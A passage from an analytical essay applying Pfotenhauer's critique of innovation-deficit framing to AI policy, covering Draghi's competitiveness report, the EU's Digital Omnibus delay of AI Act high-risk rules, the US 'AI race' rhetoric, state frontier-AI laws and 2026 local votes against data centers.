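By 2023 Pfotenhauer was cautiously optimistic. He saw demands for ever more innovation giving way to demands for better innovation, which would take account of who benefits, who bears the burdens and what kind of future it creates. His main evidence was the OECD's 2019 recommendation on responsible innovation in neurotechnology, in which the organization advises governments, firms and research institutions to address social concerns early. He found the content unoriginal but thought it remarkable that it came from the OECD, which usually shows "an unapologetic pro-innovation bias".

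He attributed the change partly to scandals. In 2018 it emerged that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on 87 million Facebook users, and one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Innovators had become anxious not to be "the next Facebook". He also noted that *Research Policy*, the main journal of innovation studies, was publishing STS ideas, and that his department in Munich was getting more requests for help from engineers than it could handle.

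Pfotenhauer acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. He wrote that much of the interest might be instrumental and that responsible innovation might decline into box-ticking. The neurotechnology recommendation has a further weakness as evidence of a change in innovation policy, because the OECD can advise caution about brain implants and still encourage its members to compete on research spending. Its 2023 outlook on science and technology mentioned norms for responsible neurotechnology, alongside norms for biosecurity, as an example of technology governance. Pfotenhauer had criticised governments for keeping technology governance separate from innovation policy.

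His optimism is also in slight tension with the 2022 paper, in which he and his co-authors treated the OECD's interest in responsibility as a way of getting technologies accepted. The two readings are compatible, since an organisation can adopt a good idea for a self-interested reason. The essay may be more optimistic because it was addressed to STS scholars, and he wanted them to work with institutions that promote innovation.

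### The state in the 2026 chapter

Juhl, Pfotenhauer and Aarden, who wrote the 2019 paper together, returned to the subject in a 2026 chapter. In it they criticised scholars who might seem to be their allies, those who want "more state" in innovation policy. In mission-oriented policy, for example, a government chooses a goal, such as carbon-neutral cities, and directs innovation towards it. Juhl and colleagues argue that theories of this kind still treat the state mainly as an economic entity, and that the idea of the state as a hands-off facilitator has hardly changed since the Second World War.

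This would be wrong as a description of what governments did. Schot and Steinmueller list nuclear weapons, radar, jet aircraft and the space programme among the technologies that states developed for their own purposes. But Juhl and colleagues are writing about theory, and the older account supports them on that point. Economists had justified public money only for discovery and invention, while policymakers added the missions for reasons of security and prestige.

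Some of those reasons were hardly economic. In 1969 a US senator asked the physicist Robert Wilson what a new particle accelerator would contribute to the country's defence. Wilson replied that it would do nothing directly to defend the country, "except to help make it worth defending". Juhl and colleagues want theories of innovation to allow for reasons of this sort, including national identity, the expression of political will, distributive justice and basic constitutional rights.

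The chapter keeps the second premise of the 2019 argument almost unchanged. Pfotenhauer and his co-authors still think that the prominence of innovation leads people to forgo other ways of changing society. The chapter is less hopeful than the 2023 essay, in which Pfotenhauer wrote that the separation between innovation policy and technology governance was becoming much less plausible. Three years later, he and his co-authors put that separation first among the problems that theories of the state had failed to overcome.

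## AI policy justified by competitiveness

Innovation policy and technology governance are less separate in AI policy than they were, because governments now routinely ask what a safety rule will cost their economies. Pfotenhauer commented on this in a May 2025 TUM interview, *Studying socio-technical shocks in real time*, about a new research cluster for which he is the spokesperson. He said that public acceptance, social justice, political legitimacy and sustainability had become much harder to raise than a few years earlier, since discussion now revolved around "military security and competition between economic powers". He thought this unfortunate, but he seems to find it useful to argue for justice in the same terms, adding that a livable, inclusive and just society could be "a competitive advantage for Europe".

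Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger (2023), in *Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act*, asked whether sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, can reconcile innovation with safety. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, came into force in August 2024 and sets stricter rules for riskier uses. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, every member state should have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2027.

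Pfotenhauer does not seem to have applied the deficit model of innovation to AI policy in print. The analysis below uses the five dimensions of the 2019 framework, but the conclusions are not his.

### Europe's missing innovation

The European Commission came very close to stating the deficit model in its Competitiveness Compass, the economic plan it published in January 2025. Daniel Mügge, a professor at the University of Amsterdam who studies how the EU governs AI, quotes the plan critically in *AI & Innovation* (2025). According to Mügge, the Commission wrote that the EU had been falling behind other major economies for over two decades, and that the "root cause" was "a lack of innovation".

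The argument for the plan comes largely from Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2025) traced two of the Commission's aims, making business easier and spreading digital technology, to his recommendations. In *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), Draghi argued that Europe needs solid growth to pay for social inclusion, carbon neutrality and influence abroad, and that it must innovate faster to get that growth. By this reasoning, a shortage of innovation hinders all three goals.

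Draghi's headline figure is the gap between American and European GDP, which widened from slightly more than 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023 at constant prices. He also reports that the gap in GDP per person, adjusted for purchasing power, rose only from 31% to 34%. One reason for the difference is that the American population grew faster, which is not evidence that European innovation failed.

The diagnosis is also narrower than the Commission's phrase suggests. Most of Europe's "lack of innovation" is a lack of large, fast-growing technology companies. Anyone can check that claim, which makes it better than the deficit model in its pure form. Without the main computing and communications industries, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the United States between 2000 and 2019 and by 0.6% in the European countries with suitable data. Draghi considers even that difference close to zero after allowing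 for the missing member states. He adds that the comparison may understate the importance of digital technology, because American banks and professional firms also gained from using it.

Draghi's remedies are fairly broad, including cheaper energy, a more complete single market and joint investment. He also wants governments to specify market failures clearly before they support an industry. But his list of what holds innovators back resembles the "secondary diagnoses" of 2016. Europe has three of the world's top 50 research institutions by publications in leading journals, while the United States has 21. European companies get 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, and American companies get 61%. The EU has around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. Draghi mentions the AI Act here as an example of a precautionary law. A list of barriers includes the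 burden such a law places on companies but not any harm it prevents.

The Commission's page about Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness* describes the report as his "personal vision", which the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had requested. Draghi wants experts to have more say over research money, and complains in the report that EU officials, rather than "top scientists and innovation experts", mostly ran the EU's main instrument for radically new technologies. This is reasonable, since scientists are usually better than officials at judging research projects.

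A speech he gave a year later is more worrying. He said that people excuse the EU's slowness by saying it must respect a complex process, and that inertia is sometimes even "presented as respect for the rule of law" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He called this complacency, and some of it surely is. But a slow process can also give a hearing to people who would be worse off, and he offered no way to distinguish that from complacency.

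Draghi's expectations of citizens are clearest in a passage about workers. In a survey he cites, almost 70% of respondents favoured government restrictions on AI to protect jobs. He presents this as a sign of anxiety and proposes training in response. He has reasons for this. European employment has so far tended to hold up better where workers are more exposed to AI, and in one study AI assistance helped less experienced staff the most. He also wants Europe to do better than the United States at lifelong learning. But the respondents had stated a policy preference, and he does not discuss in that passage whether the restrictions would be a good idea. This is a mild version of the older deficit model, and probably the best support in the report for the claim that an innovation framing pushes other values aside.

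Draghi's measures of success are not entirely consistent. In the report, he warned against treating competitiveness as a "zero-sum game" and said that the main aim should be higher productivity. In the speech, his evidence about the frontier of AI was a count of large general-purpose models: 40 from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from the EU. Europe could raise its count by funding models that nobody uses. He also noted that only around 10% of European manufacturers used AI in 2024. That figure is closer to his stated aim of higher productivity, but it doesn't show whether the manufacturers benefited.

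### What happened to the AI Act

According to Heise's *Draghi competition report*, Draghi used his 2024 report to praise the ambitions of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but warned that their complexity and overlaps could harm European AI. By September 2025 he wanted to pause the AI Act's next stage, the rules for "high-risk" systems in areas such as health and critical infrastructure, until governments understood the drawbacks better. Businesses had already repeatedly asked the EU to "stop the clock", Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported for Euronews.

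The European Commission proposed amendments that November and, in its explanatory memorandum, placed them within a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

As of December 2026, most of the AI Act applies, but its high-risk rules do not yet. The rules for stand-alone systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, will start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI built into regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, a year late. The amendments also soften some duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but they must take measures to support that understanding.

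Unfinished technical standards also contributed to the delay, even though it looks like a victory for the competitiveness framing. The AI Act relies on these standards to set out how companies can comply with the high-risk rules. The Commission requested them from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023, and the bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. European Parliament Research counted one published standard by October 2026, with the rest still in development. A government indifferent to American and Chinese competition might also have hesitated to enforce the rules before their technical details were finished. The competitiveness framing may well have made a delay easier to agree on, and it may explain the softer duties better than it explains the new dates.

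The European Parliament and Council wrote that the amendments would not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks to achieve. That may be true of the protection people will eventually have, but the delay leaves them with less in the meantime. Someone rejected for a job by a badly designed system in early 2027 will lack safeguards that the original timetable would have provided.

The same amendments, whose stated purpose was simplification, also show that European legislators could still ban a kind of AI product. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. They also may not sell a general image generator that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the EU's AI Office gained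 a larger role in enforcement.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the amendments for a broad pause in regulation. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said that the EU had only gained time. If the competitiveness framing narrowed the options in this case, it did so less than its supporters hoped or its critics feared.

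### Does regulation hold back AI?

Draghi argues that heavy regulation protects big companies, many of which are not European, because they can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more revenue than start-ups can. Young companies may decide to stay out of the EU. He also cites research finding that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20% for European companies compared with American ones. This matters for AI because companies need large amounts of data to train models.

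The mechanism is plausible, but the figure gives limited support to his case against the AI Act. It concerns a different law, and it measures a cost to companies without counting any benefit to people from better privacy. The high-risk rules he wanted to pause did not yet apply when the United States built 40 large models and the EU built 3, so they could have contributed to that gap only by deterring people in advance.

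Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, written for the think tank Carnegie Europe, granted that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, may deter founders and investors. But she thought other obstacles mattered far more: a fragmented market, too little risk capital, and dependence on foreign cloud computing. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider has 2%.

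These numbers show that the other obstacles are large, but not that they outweigh regulation. The causes are also hard to separate, because investors may put less money into Europe partly because of its rules. Draghi himself thinks European start-ups attract little capital mainly because a divided market gives them less room to grow. He and Csernatoni agree about much of the problem, and both want a more ambitious industrial policy. They disagree mainly about whether relaxing the rules is worth the loss of democratic oversight.

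Mügge makes a more fundamental objection by asking what the innovation is for. He approves of AI that saves energy in factories, helps scientists or predicts extreme weather. He considers other uses worthless or harmful, such as better-targeted advertising that persuades people to buy clothes they soon throw away. All of these uses count as innovation and can raise GDP. He argued that much of the American lead in AI investment was money spent on technologies that would do little for the wider economy.

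That last judgment now looks weaker than the rest. Mügge was writing in March 2025, when he expected an improved ChatGPT to have only a modest effect on many businesses, and general-purpose models have since become much more capable. His main point does not depend on the forecast, since a powerful model can also be used to sell clothes. Mügge wants governments to support AI with real value to society and says this would not mean picking winners, but in practice somebody has to decide which uses qualify. Unless he can say who, the accountability problem that Pfotenhauer and his co-authors raised about innovation experts will recur with different experts.

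### A race with China

The United States leads the world on most of the measures Draghi uses, yet its government also says it must go faster. *Winning the Race* (2025), the White House's July AI Action Plan, described a race for global dominance in AI and proposed removing regulations that slow AI down, making data centers easier to build, and considering a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. President Donald Trump was still making a similar argument in November 2026. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026).

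The deficit model fits this justification badly, although one could apply it here as in Singapore and Denmark, which are also rich. If the problem were simply too little innovation, an invention made in Shanghai would be welcome, because a cheaper medicine helps patients in Ohio wherever it comes from. In a race, however, a rival's progress is a setback. The Action Plan accordingly also called for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to slow AI development in China and would not remedy a worldwide shortage of innovation.

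The claim behind the AI race is about security and relative power, and it may be true. A government that fell far behind in AI could be unable to protect its networks or its army. The objection that innovation has become an end in itself does not answer this claim, because here innovation is a means to security and power. Europeans have a similar worry. Mügge, who rejects most of the case for competitiveness, agrees that the EU depends dangerously on American technology and should build alternatives for critical systems.

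Competitiveness arguments are better judged by whether a particular rule would affect the AI race. Requiring developers to test the most powerful models before release might delay them by some weeks, and whether those weeks matter for national security is debatable. Rules about software that screens job applicants have very little to do with military strength. Politicians who cite the race to weaken both kinds of rules extend a serious argument to cases it does not cover. The critique of framing is most useful in AI policy for such cases, even though the deficit model itself does not quite apply.

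Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticized the security argument for deregulating AI on security grounds. Abiri argued that AI capabilities spread so quickly that a country gives up lasting safeguards for a lead of a few months, and that every country becomes less safe if its rivals do the same. He also thought that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty. His argument is weaker if a short lead is valuable, which could be the case if AI speeds up AI research and the lead grows, or if the leading country can use the time to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems.

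American states have passed AI laws despite this framing. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

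These laws are evidence against the claim that talk of a race makes regulation unthinkable, but weaker evidence against the claim that it narrows the choices. New York's law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and much of what the three states require is disclosure. Legislators may have kept the laws modest because they feared harming innovation, or because they thought disclosure was a sensible place to start. Records of the legislative debates could help show which.

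### The votes against data centers

Pfotenhauer and his co-authors expected deficit reasoning to lead to social and political conflict, and AI has recently caused a lot of it. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count. The restrictions won almost everywhere, as Political Wire (2026) reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota.

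The federal government had presented data centers as necessary to win a race, but the people who would live beside them rejected them for more ordinary reasons. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) mentions utility bills, water use and air pollution. People object to quarries and waste incinerators on similar grounds, even though nobody tells them that their country lacks these facilities, so the votes don't necessarily confirm Pfotenhauer's critique. The neighbours of a data center also bear many of the burdens while most of the benefits go elsewhere, which would cause trouble however the project was described.

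Opponents also tend to put a measure on the ballot where they are already numerous, so 40 victories out of 41 are weak evidence of opinion in the rest of the country.

The framing could still have made things worse. If officials brushed aside questions about water by talking about China, residents may have concluded, like Wynne's sheep farmers, that the authorities were not listening. To test this, researchers could compare towns where officials justified a project by the national race with towns where they justified it by local tax revenue or jobs. The proposals would need to be similar, with similar effects on bills and water. The prediction would have some support if opposition grew faster where officials talked about the race, and residents there trusted them less afterwards.
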